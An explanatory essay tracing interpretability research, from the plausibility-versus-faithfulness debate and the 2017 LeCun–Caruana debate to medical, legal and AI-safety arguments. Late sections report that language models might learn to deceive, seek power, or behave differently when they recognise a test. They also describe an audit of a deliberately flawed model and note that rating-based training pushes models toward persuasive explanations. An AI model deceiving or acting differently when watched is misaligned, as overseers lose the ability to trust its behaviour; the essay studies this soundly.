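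Suppose a pneumonia model has learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. A doctor would probably rate an explanation that mentions only age and blood pressure higher than one that also mentions asthma, even though the first leaves out the most dangerous thing about the model.

Herman expected the problem to get worse over time. Researchers publish the methods that score best, and others copy them without knowing whether the high scores came from accurate explanations or from explanations that matched what people expected. The table that Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to build would have the same bias, and so would anything an algorithm learned from it.

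She proposed two remedies. One was to produce explanations in two steps. A researcher would first fit the most faithful tree possible, perhaps 40 levels deep, and then cut it to ten levels for the reader. Anyone could then measure how much faithfulness the cut had cost. The other was to add the reader's beliefs to the formula that the explanation minimises:

$$C\sum_i \big(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\big)^2$$

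The first *y* is what the reader expects for case *i*, the second is what the explanation predicts, and *C*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the reader trusts their own judgement. A larger *C* moves the explanation closer to the reader's beliefs, which seems to be what Herman was warning against, but the developer would at least know how strongly those beliefs influenced the explanation and could adjust that influence. She conceded that finding out what each reader believes would take substantial resources and never be complete.

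Her paper has no experiments. The objection also doesn't affect all human tests equally. It is most serious for ratings and for one test suggested by Doshi-Velez and Kim, in which people pick the better of two explanations. It is less serious when people have to predict the model's output, because the doctor who never learned about the asthma pattern will make wrong predictions for asthmatic patients, if the test includes any.

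Later researchers accepted the distinction and gave it new names. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cited Herman and separated plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case. According to *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), they also wanted faithfulness to be evaluated without human involvement.

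Researchers can test an explanation without human evaluators by changing the model's input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes this approach and applies a related one to dementia forecasts, splitting each written explanation into claims that can be checked separately.

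This only partly answers Herman. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness rests on assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions can vary between tasks and models, and calls validation an open problem. Language models have also made the original worry more pressing. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that this in effect trains them to give plausible explanations. Herman imagined researchers gradually drifting towards persuasive methods, but this training pushes a model towards persuasion directly.

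### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who study the internals of networks now have much more precise tests, most of which don't involve people. Barez and colleagues recommend checking five things: whether a method identifies the right parts of a network, how much of a behaviour those parts account for, whether the findings hold when the random seed or wording changes, whether the parts cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation.

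For the causal question, they give a score for how necessary a part is:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the part disabled}}{\text{normal performance}}$$

The researcher disables a part by replacing its activity with reference values, such as an average. If a model normally gets 80% of a set of questions right and only 20% with the part disabled, the part's necessity is 0.75. A second score measures how well the model does when everything *except* that part is disabled. Researchers have built several public benchmarks for causal claims. One of them, RAVEL, swaps internal values between inputs to test whether a method can find where a model represents a given concept.

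A good score on one set of inputs may still mislead. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man, the neuron might be responding to men or to doctors, and only the second would suggest bias. The researcher needs sentences that separate the two. Lee and colleagues want every such claim to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) had already called for falsifiable claims.

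For the human question, Barez and colleagues recommend much the same test as Doshi-Velez and Kim. People predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation, and the difference in accuracy is the explanation's score. Barez and colleagues call human studies a bottleneck because they are slow, expensive and subjective. They also complain that researchers often show an explanation is understandable without checking that it is faithful to the model, which rewards persuasive explanations, as Herman feared.

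Human studies are still rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in a large database. Only 253 used terms for human testing in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, tested an explanation on people.

The true share is almost certainly higher. The search would have missed any study that the abstract didn't mention, and its list of phrases included "user evaluation" and "user test" but not "user study", a very common term. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey by Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested their methods with users and one in three offered only anecdotes. One in five is probably closer to the truth for prominent research, which would still mean that most people who propose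 a method never find out whether it helps anyone.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that most user studies in medicine measure understanding, trust and performance. Trust is the hardest of these to interpret, since the apartment experiments showed that people can report more confidence in a model without relying on it more.

Many of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues found were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to stand in for pilots or doctors. Some simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no.

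## Is interpretability needed at all?

Few researchers check whether explanations help anyone, so interpretability research as a whole may be misplaced. Yann LeCun of Facebook argued something close to this at the Long Beach symposium in December 2017. He thought a model should be judged by whether it works, as shown by careful testing. The debate has continued since, at first mostly about medicine and more recently about AI systems far more capable than those of 2017.

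### The debate in Long Beach

NIPS had promised a moderated debate, with speakers on each side and questions after each argument. The motion was essentially that machine learning needs interpretability. Caruana argued for it and LeCun against it. NeurIPS names only one other debater, Patrice Simard, but four people were on the stage. Simard probably sided with Caruana, his colleague at Microsoft. The fourth person was probably Kilian Weinberger, a machine-learning researcher at Cornell, on LeCun's side.

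*My NIPS write up*, a data scientist's account of the conference, describes an audience excited by the argument and by the "celebrities" making it. A recording of the debate exists, but many people followed it through a Twitter summary that lost much of the context.

LeCun preferred good predictions to good interpretability, and he thought people should come to trust models as they do drugs, through testing. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Drug developers test a new compound on animals, then on people in stages, and they stop a trial early if too many patients die or if the drug clearly works.

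Caruana answered with the example of the asthmatic pneumonia patients. He argued that a test can itself be faulty, and that people may not notice unless they can read the model. LeCun conceded only that one has to test carefully.

One statistician, who had read only the Twitter summary, took LeCun to mean that drug trials consist of trying things and hoping that not too many people die. He objected that trial design and medical ethics exist to prevent exactly this, and that people who build predictive AI had shown little interest in either. He also complained that all four debaters were men. (The symposium's other panel was more balanced, since NIPS lists three women among its five members.)

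Several readers defended LeCun. One pointed out that he had described the stages of a trial and the rules for stopping it. Others added that even well-run trials put patients at risk, and that approved drugs still kill some people because no trial is large enough to detect every rare side effect. This is a fair defence of LeCun's account of medicine, but also a reason not to rely on trials alone.

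The statistician's position was more moderate than his complaint. He saw no need to interpret a program that learns to play Go, because it can generate as many practice games as it needs. In his own work, collecting new data was expensive or harmed people, so he wanted to be able to check whether a prediction made sense.

### What can a test miss?

Drug trials are a much more demanding test than machine-learning models usually get. Researchers usually set aside part of the data before training and then check the model's predictions on it. Caruana and colleagues tested their pneumonia models this way. Any flaw in the training data will normally be in the set-aside data too.

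Suppose that one in ten pneumonia patients at a hospital has asthma. The figures below are invented. The last column shows what would happen if the hospital relied on a model to decide whom to admit and therefore sent the asthmatics home.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Die under present care | Die if the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 90% | 12% | 12% |
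| All | 100% | 11.3% | 13.3% |

A model trained on the hospital's records will learn that asthmatics have a 5% risk of death. The asthmatics in the set-aside data also received prompt care, and about 5% of them died, so the model looks accurate. If a developer corrected the risk to 25%, the model would do worse on this test. Adding more records from the same hospital would only make people more confident in the incorrect 5% figure.

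A randomised trial is much better, because the model's decisions would change who gets treated. But if the hospital assigned 1,000 patients to the doctors and 1,000 to the model, it should expect about 113 deaths in the first group and 133 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one trial in six. Among the hundred or so asthmatics in each group, the expected deaths are 5 and 25. That difference is hard to miss if somebody looks at asthmatics separately, and reading the model is a good way to find out that they need a separate check.

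The dangerous model can even have the better average. Suppose it cuts the death rate among patients without asthma from 12% to 9%, because it spots high-risk cases better than the doctors do. The overall death rate then falls from 11.3% to 10.6%. LeCun could fairly say that the hospital should use this model, since it saves lives. But a hospital that had read the model could first make sure that asthmatics still got a bed, and the overall death rate would then be only 8.6%.

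A trial would also reveal the flaw only after asthmatics had died because of it. Drug developers reduce this risk by testing on animals first. A hospital's nearest equivalent is to run the model without acting on its output, but asthmatics would then continue to get prompt care, so the flaw would stay hidden.

All this supports Caruana, although, as in the apartment-price experiments, people who can read a model may still miss a serious error.

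Eleven days after the debate, David Bau's *In Code We Trust?* (2017) made a more general case against relying on tests. Bau argued that nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible cases, because even 1,000 yes-or-no facts have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰¹. He was responding to the view, which he said many of his physician friends held, that a rigorous trial is the best possible proof.

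This argument is weaker than it looks, because a tester doesn't need to try every input. If a model makes no serious mistake on *n* randomly chosen cases, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% standard, comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model handles 3,000 cases without a serious mistake, one can be fairly confident that it makes fewer than one per thousand cases, however many inputs are possible. Testing becomes impractical when mistakes must be much rarer. The symposium's organisers worried about rare but serious mistakes by self-driving cars. To show that a car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, its maker would need about 300 million miles without one, and might have to start again after a major software update.

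Bau's second argument is stronger. The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, but people change their businesses, technology and governments, and adversaries look for ways to beat any new system. He wanted code to follow rules that people can understand, so that they can predict what it will do in untested situations. He agreed that tests would be enough in a small world that never changed. The problem interested him so much that he chose it for his dissertation.

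### Should researchers wait for theory?

Bau was reacting to another quarrel at the same conference. Ali Rahimi, accepting an award for work published a decade earlier, had compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers used many methods without understanding why they worked. LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this insulting and wrong. He valued understanding, but argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory, as telescopes came before a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics.

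LeCun also thought that Rahimi's attitude had already done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite plenty of evidence that they worked, because there was no mathematical guarantee that training would succeed. They had turned instead to methods that were easier to analyse, which LeCun compared to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

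These are good reasons to let researchers build systems they don't yet understand, but less persuasive reasons to let a hospital use them, which was what worried Caruana. Explaining why neural networks learn so well is also a slightly different problem from finding out what a particular network has learned. A doctor who had a complete theory of why networks learn would not necessarily know that one of them had learned to send asthmatics home, and Caruana found that pattern without any such theory.

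*My NIPS write up* argues for interpretability on grounds that even someone who cares only about progress might accept. It borrows the idea of "research debt" from an essay by Chris Olah and Shan Carter. Programmers who write messy code get a product sooner but find it harder to improve later, and the data scientist expected the same of researchers who tried random changes to get small gains in accuracy. He doubted that deep learning would produce much better results without better understanding. He was badly wrong, as deep learning has improved enormously since 2017, largely through bigger models and more computation.

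### Is it wrong to prefer a less accurate model?

LeCun's aspirin argument later became standard in medical ethics. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard trace its development in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2022) before arguing against it. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors had prescribed aspirin for almost a century without knowing its mechanism, and that they still weren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. The cardiologist Eric Topol gave the example of electroconvulsive therapy, which works well for severe depression although nobody knows how.

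London then assumed that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. If so, a hospital that insists on an interpretable model will misdiagnose some patients whom a black box would have diagnosed correctly. He concluded that, without firm evidence of some other benefit, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". The public may agree. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

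But the comparison with aspirin has a weakness, because aspirin acts on the body in much the same way at every hospital, while a model may depend on how one hospital treats its patients or keeps its records. A good result at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will perform at others.

Hatherley and colleagues make a different objection, which is that accurate predictions don't help patients until a doctor acts on them. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they are experts, have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. Suppose that a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own. A black box is right 95% of the time, but she follows it in only 60% of cases. A readable model is right 92% of the time and she follows it in 90% of cases. If she picks these cases at random, the results are:

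$$\text{black box: } 0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 80\% = 89\%$$

$$\text{readable model: } 0.9 \times 92\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 90.8\%$$

The less accurate model gives the better result. But the example assumes that doctors will follow a model more often if they can read it, and the apartment-price experiments found no sign of this among ordinary people. Experts may be different, and a doctor could do better than these figures suggest if reading the model helped her tell when it was wrong.

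Accuracy isn't always a doctor's first concern. Hatherley and colleagues describe interviews with pathologists, some of whom wanted software only to point out suspicious areas on a slide. One said the software didn't have to be very accurate, because the pathologist would examine the area anyway. For that job, knowing why the software had picked an area might be more useful than high accuracy.

Hatherley and colleagues doubt that a hospital could avoid the choice by adding a post hoc explanation to its most accurate model. An explanation shows the doctor what led to a judgement, but it may not justify the judgement by giving her reasons to believe it is right. If software highlights the part of a breast scan that led it to classify a patient as high-risk, a doctor who disagrees with the classification still has little reason to change her mind.

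London's argument also depends on interpretable models being less accurate. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, a talk he gave a year after the debate, Caruana accepted that the most accurate models were usually hard to understand, and said that this limited how accurate a safe model could be. Rudin, as before, denied that interpretable models had to be less accurate. *The Standard Interpretable Model* now supports her view with theory and experiments. It argues that a model can meet formal conditions for interpretability and still be flexible enough to represent anything a black box can, so any trade-off comes from how people design their models.

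Readable models of equal accuracy may be hard to find for some problems, but a hospital that has one loses no accuracy by using it, which weakens London's charge. Where the readable model is less accurate, London and Hatherley and colleagues disagree less than the phrase "lethal prejudice" suggests. London rejects a blanket preference for simple models, Hatherley and colleagues reject one for accurate models, and both would presumably want to know which model leaves patients healthier. According to Hatherley and colleagues, even the most accurate medical AI systems in 2022 had little evidence that they improved patients' health.

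### What exactly won't the doctor accept?

Supporters of interpretability often said that doctors would refuse to use a model they couldn't understand. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a paper for the Long Beach symposium, Lipton (2017) complained that hardly anyone had asked doctors what they wanted. He agreed that people were right to be uneasy about models in hospitals, banks and courts, but he thought researchers had started producing solutions before defining the problem.

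Some demands may be impossible to meet with an explanation. Suppose a bank's customers object that a program that doesn't know what a loan is should not decide who gets one. However clearly the bank presents the program's weights, the program still won't know what a loan is. To satisfy these customers, the bank would need a person or a fundamentally different kind of AI.

Other complaints about neural networks also apply to simple models. A linear model can also learn an accidental correlation, and like a network, it has no built-in notion of fairness. A hospital that replaces a network with logistic regression may therefore get a model that is easier to read without solving the problem that prompted the change.

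Lipton was just as critical of people who dismissed the subject by arguing that human decisions aren't interpretable either. He wrote that every speaker at the symposium could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected this to lead to a trip to California. He doubted that anyone who says people can't explain their actions lives by that belief and never asks another person for a reason.

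He thought both sides were using one word for several things. A linear model is simple, but it doesn't reveal how the world works. A person is complex and may lie or give an incomplete account, but can usually describe what they were trying to achieve and why they expected it to work. A doctor who asks a colleague for an explanation wants that kind of description, which a list of weights doesn't provide.

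LeCun was still making the comparison with people in December 2023, in a conversation with Topol hosted by the medical AI company Nabla, which Cassan summarises in *AI in Healthcare*. LeCun said that passengers trust a taxi driver's brain without being able to explain it, and that people's explanations of their own decisions are "mostly rationalizations". He thought the demand for explanations was usually about whether people would accept a system, which he considered more a social question than a technical one. He still proposed testing and clinical trials as the answer.

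He has a point about rationalisation, which Lipton had partly granted. But passengers have other reasons to trust a taxi driver. The driver has passed a test, doesn't want to crash and, unlike many networks, makes the sort of mistakes other people make.

Topol agreed with LeCun that accuracy and benefit to patients should come first, but complained that many of the algorithms American regulators had cleared for medical use lacked solid evidence. This is a practical problem for LeCun's view that tests can replace explanations, because in much of medicine the tests hadn't been done. Topol also wanted trials to compare AI alone with AI plus a doctor, instead of setting machines against doctors. Such a trial could include a readable model and measure whether it helps.

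Lipton recommended bringing doctors, lenders and other affected people into the discussion. Nobody had agreed on what an interpretable model should do for a doctor, whereas everyone agrees on a task like recognising ripe fruit, which an engineer can program without knowing much about the fruit trade. He praised a recent event at New York University's law school for mixing policy experts, machine-learning researchers and people who worked in medicine, policing, journalism and lending. He wrote that machine-learning conferences would publish a new "interpretable" algorithm but not a paper questioning whether it deserved the name, so researchers had little career incentive to raise the question.

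### A right to an explanation

People may also be entitled to an explanation whether or not it makes anyone healthier or richer. Simply Statistics' *When do we need interpretability?* (2017) predicted that demand for interpretability would grow because machine learning was succeeding. The post compared interpretability to reproducibility, which scientists had once thought only some kinds of research needed. That distinction was fading, and the post predicted the same for interpretability as models spread and the public formed its own expectations of them.

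European law was already moving in this direction. At the first WHI in 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of Oxford argued that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation" for people affected by an algorithm's decision. The following year, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the regulation contains no such right. Its binding text entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but only the non-binding preamble mentions an explanation of a particular decision. On their reading, an applicant refused by a bank could find out roughly how the bank's system worked but not why it had refused her.

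Lipton noticed that machine-learning papers tended to mention the regulation in passing and cite only Goodman and Flaxman, who had written for machine-learning researchers. Many researchers were therefore justifying their work with a disputed legal claim, probably without knowing it was disputed.

The EU's Court of Justice resolved much of the dispute in February 2025. A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also includes a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems.

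So Goodman and Flaxman were closer to the eventual answer, but the ruling doesn't require a readable model. A company can run a black-box model on altered applications to see how different data would have changed the result. SHAP scores would be a poor substitute for this, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the scores can't reliably show whether raising a feature would raise the output.

The law also shows a gap in LeCun's argument. A bank may have an excellent reason to use a credit model that is right 99% of the time, but an applicant who thinks she is in the other 1% can't use the model's average accuracy to contest the decision. She needs to know which facts about her mattered, in case one of them is wrong.

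### When transparency does harm

LeCun thought explanations were often unnecessary. Weller (2017) went further in *Challenges for Transparency*, using work on privacy, economics, fairness and games with several players to identify settings in which transparency can make things worse. He presented this survey in Sydney, then gave an invited talk on it that December at a NIPS workshop on safety-critical environments.

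Explanations can compromise privacy. A hospital that justifies a diagnosis by showing similar past patients may reveal something about those patients. Openness can also help people cheat, for example if a bank publishes the exact rules it uses to detect fraud. And the person who receives an explanation isn't always the one who benefits. An online shop may explain a recommendation mainly because customers who see a reason buy more.

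In a less obvious case from game theory, accurate information leaves everyone worse off. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel to the same town by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

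Now a navigation app shows everyone a very short lane that connects the two narrow roads. A driver who uses it can avoid both wide roads, and since a narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, this always looks faster. All 4,000 drivers take the lane, so each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip lasts 80, which is longer than it was before they knew about the lane. Nobody can do better by going back to a wide road, because that trip would take 85 minutes.

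Most of these examples are about who should receive information and how much, not whether anyone should understand the model. A bank can let an auditor inspect its fraud rules without publishing them, and a hospital can let its doctors read a pneumonia model without showing them other patients' records. The examples therefore do little to weaken Caruana's case for reading a model before using it, but they are more of a problem for anyone who treats transparency as good in itself.

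### Amodei's case for urgency

The debaters in 2017 mostly had in mind models that do one job, such as estimating a patient's risk. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and by then head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument about general-purpose language models in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that developers grow these systems more than they build them, so they can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive people or to seek power. He wanted developers to have the equivalent of a brain scan to look for such tendencies, and he hoped that by 2027 it would reliably detect most problems.

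He also gave a legal reason, which would have been familiar to people at NIPS 2017 in Long Beach. Lenders can't use an opaque model for some mortgage decisions because the law requires them to explain the result.

Amodei's concern about deception raises a problem for LeCun's comparison that the pneumonia case does not. A drug acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but a capable language model can sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently when it does. Developers would then learn very little from the 3/*n* calculation, because a model that behaved well in every test might not behave well in use. In principle, somebody who could read the model's internal computations might still detect the difference.

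Anthropic had some early evidence that this could work. Its researchers deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and asked several teams to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools. But the teams knew there was a flaw to find, while a developer examining a new model doesn't know whether it has one or what kind to look for.

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published in May 2025, he argued that interpretability tools miss a lot and that researchers can't reliably tell how much. A scan that found no sign of deception would therefore be weak evidence that there was none. He considered testing a model from the outside unreliable too, and recommended using both methods in the hope that one would catch some of what the other missed.

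## What did researchers worried about advanced AI bring to these meetings?

Amodei hoped that people could check a powerful AI system by looking inside it. Others who worried about advanced AI had argued for this earlier, before the first workshop in New York, though mostly in a few lines. One of them, Victoria Krakovna, also presented a method at the workshop.

### The early case for transparent AI

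*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people can be more confident in a system if they can read it as well as test it. MIRI is a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, but it took most of this argument from engineers. Testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but nobody can try every input. If people can also read the system, experts can check its reasoning, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that it meets a specification. Engineers had already done this for parts of flight-control software, railway systems and pacemakers.

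MIRI added that reliability should come before capability wherever failures could be serious, especially in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The most capable methods tended to be the least transparent, so MIRI suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque ones more transparent. Because the most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks, the work on making opaque methods more transparent has turned out to matter more.

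MIRI also had doubts about this argument. A program with 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but it was unclear whether this would still be true with 100,000 of each. Lipton later made a similar point about size. Transparency might also depend as much on the display as on the system behind it. MIRI gave the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship shot down partly because the ship's missile system had an unclear display. Proofs also have limits, since they cover only the conditions that somebody thought to specify.

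MIRI thanked Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano for their comments on the post. Three years later, both co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, two others and Olah, who was already known for visualising neural networks. *Concrete Problems* puts interpretability in a list of related subjects near the end, rather than among its five problems, and covers it in a single question about how people can understand what complicated systems are doing. It gives four references, two of them to Olah's work and one to a paper led by Jason Yosinski, who later helped to run the Long Beach symposium.

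Amodei and colleagues did discuss another kind of transparency, which would make a robot's behaviour easier to understand without anyone having to look inside it. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward depends on a thorough inspection of the office, but the robot only occasionally learns the result. The rest of the time it has to rely on clues that are easier to get, such as whether the user looks pleased. If it hides a mess under the rug, it can no longer use the user's reaction to judge how well it is doing, which gives it a reason not to hide messes. Amodei and colleagues also mentioned training an agent so that an observer could easily infer its goal from its actions.

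Interpretability had a more definite place in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which Richard Mallah wrote as background for the Beneficial AI 2017 conference. Mallah listed "Interpretability of Blackboxes" under the heading of control, as a way to monitor AI systems. The same part of the survey covers systems that let people interrupt them and ways for people to supervise tasks they can't check in full. Monitoring takes up less than two of the survey's 36 pages.

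Mallah also argued that long-term researchers benefit from working on existing systems because they can build and test their methods now. Some of those methods might work on far more powerful systems, and researchers would at least learn from the failures what doesn't scale.

Someone at the 2016 or 2017 meetings who wondered how their work might apply to far more capable systems probably had little to read. Olah had thought about how interpretability could make AGI safer, but people outside his circle would have had trouble learning his views. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 blog post, lists four ways he expected interpretability to help and notes that his ideas hadn't really been recorded before. By contrast, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) names a strong motivation towards AI safety as one of the features that distinguish mechanistic interpretability from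 other approaches.

### Krakovna's route to interpretability

Krakovna is the clearest example of a safety-motivated researcher at the four meetings. She describes her career in a short Future of Life Institute profile, *Victoria Krakovna*. As a doctoral student, she got involved in the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well, many of whom worry about advanced AI. She became convinced that AI safety and the long-term future were important, and co-founded the institute. She says this influenced her thesis work "towards machine learning", and that she "ended up" working on interpretability. After her doctorate, she joined the safety team at DeepMind.

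She seems to have moved from statistics towards machine learning because of her concerns, but she doesn't say that she chose interpretability because she thought it was the best way to make advanced AI safe, so chance may have played a part in that choice.

Her thesis, *Building Interpretable Models* (Krakovna, 2016), is more explicit. It opens with a two-page chapter on why interpretability matters. Most of her reasons would have been familiar at any of the workshops: people were starting to use machine learning in medicine, the European Union was regulating automated decisions, and models made different mistakes from people. But she also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and warned that as these methods became "more autonomous and powerful", avoiding accidents would be a crucial and difficult challenge, which made it all the more important to understand models' weaknesses. Amodei and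 colleagues had thanked her for detailed feedback on *Concrete Problems*.

She also explains in the thesis why she worked on neural networks. She thought the most reliable way to get an interpretable model was to build one from scratch, and she had built a classifier that sorts features into relevant and irrelevant groups and draws the links between them. But she expected that people might keep using popular opaque methods anyway, so she also worked with Finale Doshi-Velez, one of her thesis advisers, to try to make one of those methods easier to understand.

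### Adding a readable model to a neural network

In *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, written for the New York workshop, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) combined two programs that read text one character at a time and predict the next. One was a small LSTM, the type of neural network that Lipton and colleagues had used on intensive-care records. The other was a much simpler model, a hidden Markov model (HMM).

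An HMM assumes that the text is always in one of a few hidden states. One table of probabilities gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state, and another gives the chance that each state produces each character. If *pᵢ* is the current probability of state *i*, *Tᵢⱼ* is the chance of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and *Eⱼ(y)* is the chance that state *j* produces character *y*, the prediction is

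$$P(y) = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\,T_{ij}\,E_j(y)$$

Suppose an HMM has two states, "in a word" and "in a gap". The gap state always produces a space, and the word state never does. The model assigns a 90% probability to being in a word, a word has a 20% chance of ending at each step, and a gap never follows another gap. The probability that the next character is a space is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Anyone can check this from the transition and emission tables. But training doesn't name the states, so a person has to work out what each one means from the text it goes with.

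This simplicity limits an HMM, because it carries forward only which state it is probably in. With ten states, that isn't much information. An LSTM carries forward a list of numbers, which can hold more but is harder to interpret.

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained the HMM first. At each character, they gave its state probabilities to the last layer of the network, next to the LSTM's own numbers:

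$$\text{scores} = W h_t + V p_t + b$$

Here *h* is the LSTM's list of numbers and *p* is the HMM's list of state probabilities. *W*, *V* and *b* are weights that the network learns, and the scores become probabilities for the next character. The HMM has already learned the simple patterns, so the LSTM only has to learn what the HMM misses. The researchers hoped that a smaller LSTM would then be enough, with few enough numbers for a person to examine each one.

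They also tried two variations. One trained both parts together, which took about ten times as long. The other left an ordinary LSTM unchanged and fitted an HMM to its internal numbers afterwards. On Shakespeare's text, this HMM made worse predictions than one trained directly on the text.

The data were one million characters of Shakespeare, five million of source code from the Linux operating system, and five million from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez reported the Shakespeare and Linux results again in a revised paper that November. The table shows the average logarithm of the probability each model assigned to the correct next character, so numbers closer to zero are better. The hybrids in the table have a ten-state HMM that was trained first.

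| Numbers in the LSTM's state | Linux, LSTM alone | Linux, hybrid | Shakespeare, LSTM alone | Shakespeare, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.54 | −2.33 | −2.41 | −2.30 |
| 10 | −2.17 | −2.14 | −2.23 | −2.19 |
| 15 | −2.03 | −1.96 | −2.10 | −2.13 |
| 20 | −1.88 | −1.87 | −2.03 | −2.05 |

The ten-state HMM alone scored −2.76 on Linux and −2.69 on Shakespeare. On Linux, adding it to the smallest LSTM raised the typical probability of the correct character from about 7.9% to 9.7%. But the benefit mostly disappeared as the LSTM grew, and on Shakespeare the two larger hybrids did slightly worse than the LSTM alone. Simply doubling the smallest LSTM from five numbers to ten also helped more than adding the HMM did. (Training both parts together gave better results on Shakespeare, but not usually on Linux.)

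The hybrid is therefore useful mainly for what a reader can learn from it, rather than for its accuracy. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured each character of the text according to the HMM's state. In Shakespeare, one colour marked spaces, another punctuation and the ends of words, and a third some of the vowels. In the Linux code, the HMM separated comments and indentation from other spaces. They then sorted the LSTM's numbers into ten clusters, coloured the text by cluster, and found that the LSTM had learned partly different things, such as the difference between opening and closing brackets.

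The individual numbers were less informative. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez fitted a decision tree to predict each of the LSTM's ten numbers from the preceding characters, and found that most of them tracked the symbols that mark comments in the code. They concluded that the network had probably spread this information over several numbers. This is a problem for the plan to shrink the LSTM and read its numbers one by one, because even in a network this small, each number may not represent a separate idea.

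They judged the colours themselves and did not test whether the colours helped anyone else predict or correct the model's mistakes. Eight months later, Doshi-Velez and Kim urged researchers to run such tests.

The paper gave healthcare as a reason for the work, since doctors were reluctant to let an opaque system make important decisions. The November version therefore added a medical task, detecting heartbeats from six signals recorded in intensive care. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez used 200,000 time points from one patient, and in a separate experiment trained the models on 15 patients and tested them on five others. Guessing 50% every time would score −0.69. On the single patient, the best models scored −0.33 and the best HMM alone scored −0.34. On the new patients, the best scores for the HMM, the LSTM and the hybrid were all −0.54, and all three did worse when the researchers grouped the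 signals into categories.

On the task closest to the paper's stated purpose, the readable model, an HMM, worked about as well alone as it did with a neural network, an LSTM, attached. A hospital with these results could reasonably use the HMM alone. The experiment is small, but it supports Rudin's view that researchers should try a transparent model before they explain a black box.

Neither version of the paper mentions long-term risk. Besides healthcare, both mention networks that confidently misclassify altered images, and Google Photos, which had labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. A reader who didn't know who Krakovna was would have had no reason to connect the workshop paper with AGI.

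### Varshney's engineering approach

Kush Varshney, who organised the workshop where Krakovna presented, had come to interpretability from safety engineering. His definition of safety implies that he wanted to reduce the chance of serious harm, whether or not anyone could estimate that chance. He borrowed four general strategies from other kinds of engineering and looked for a machine-learning version of each.

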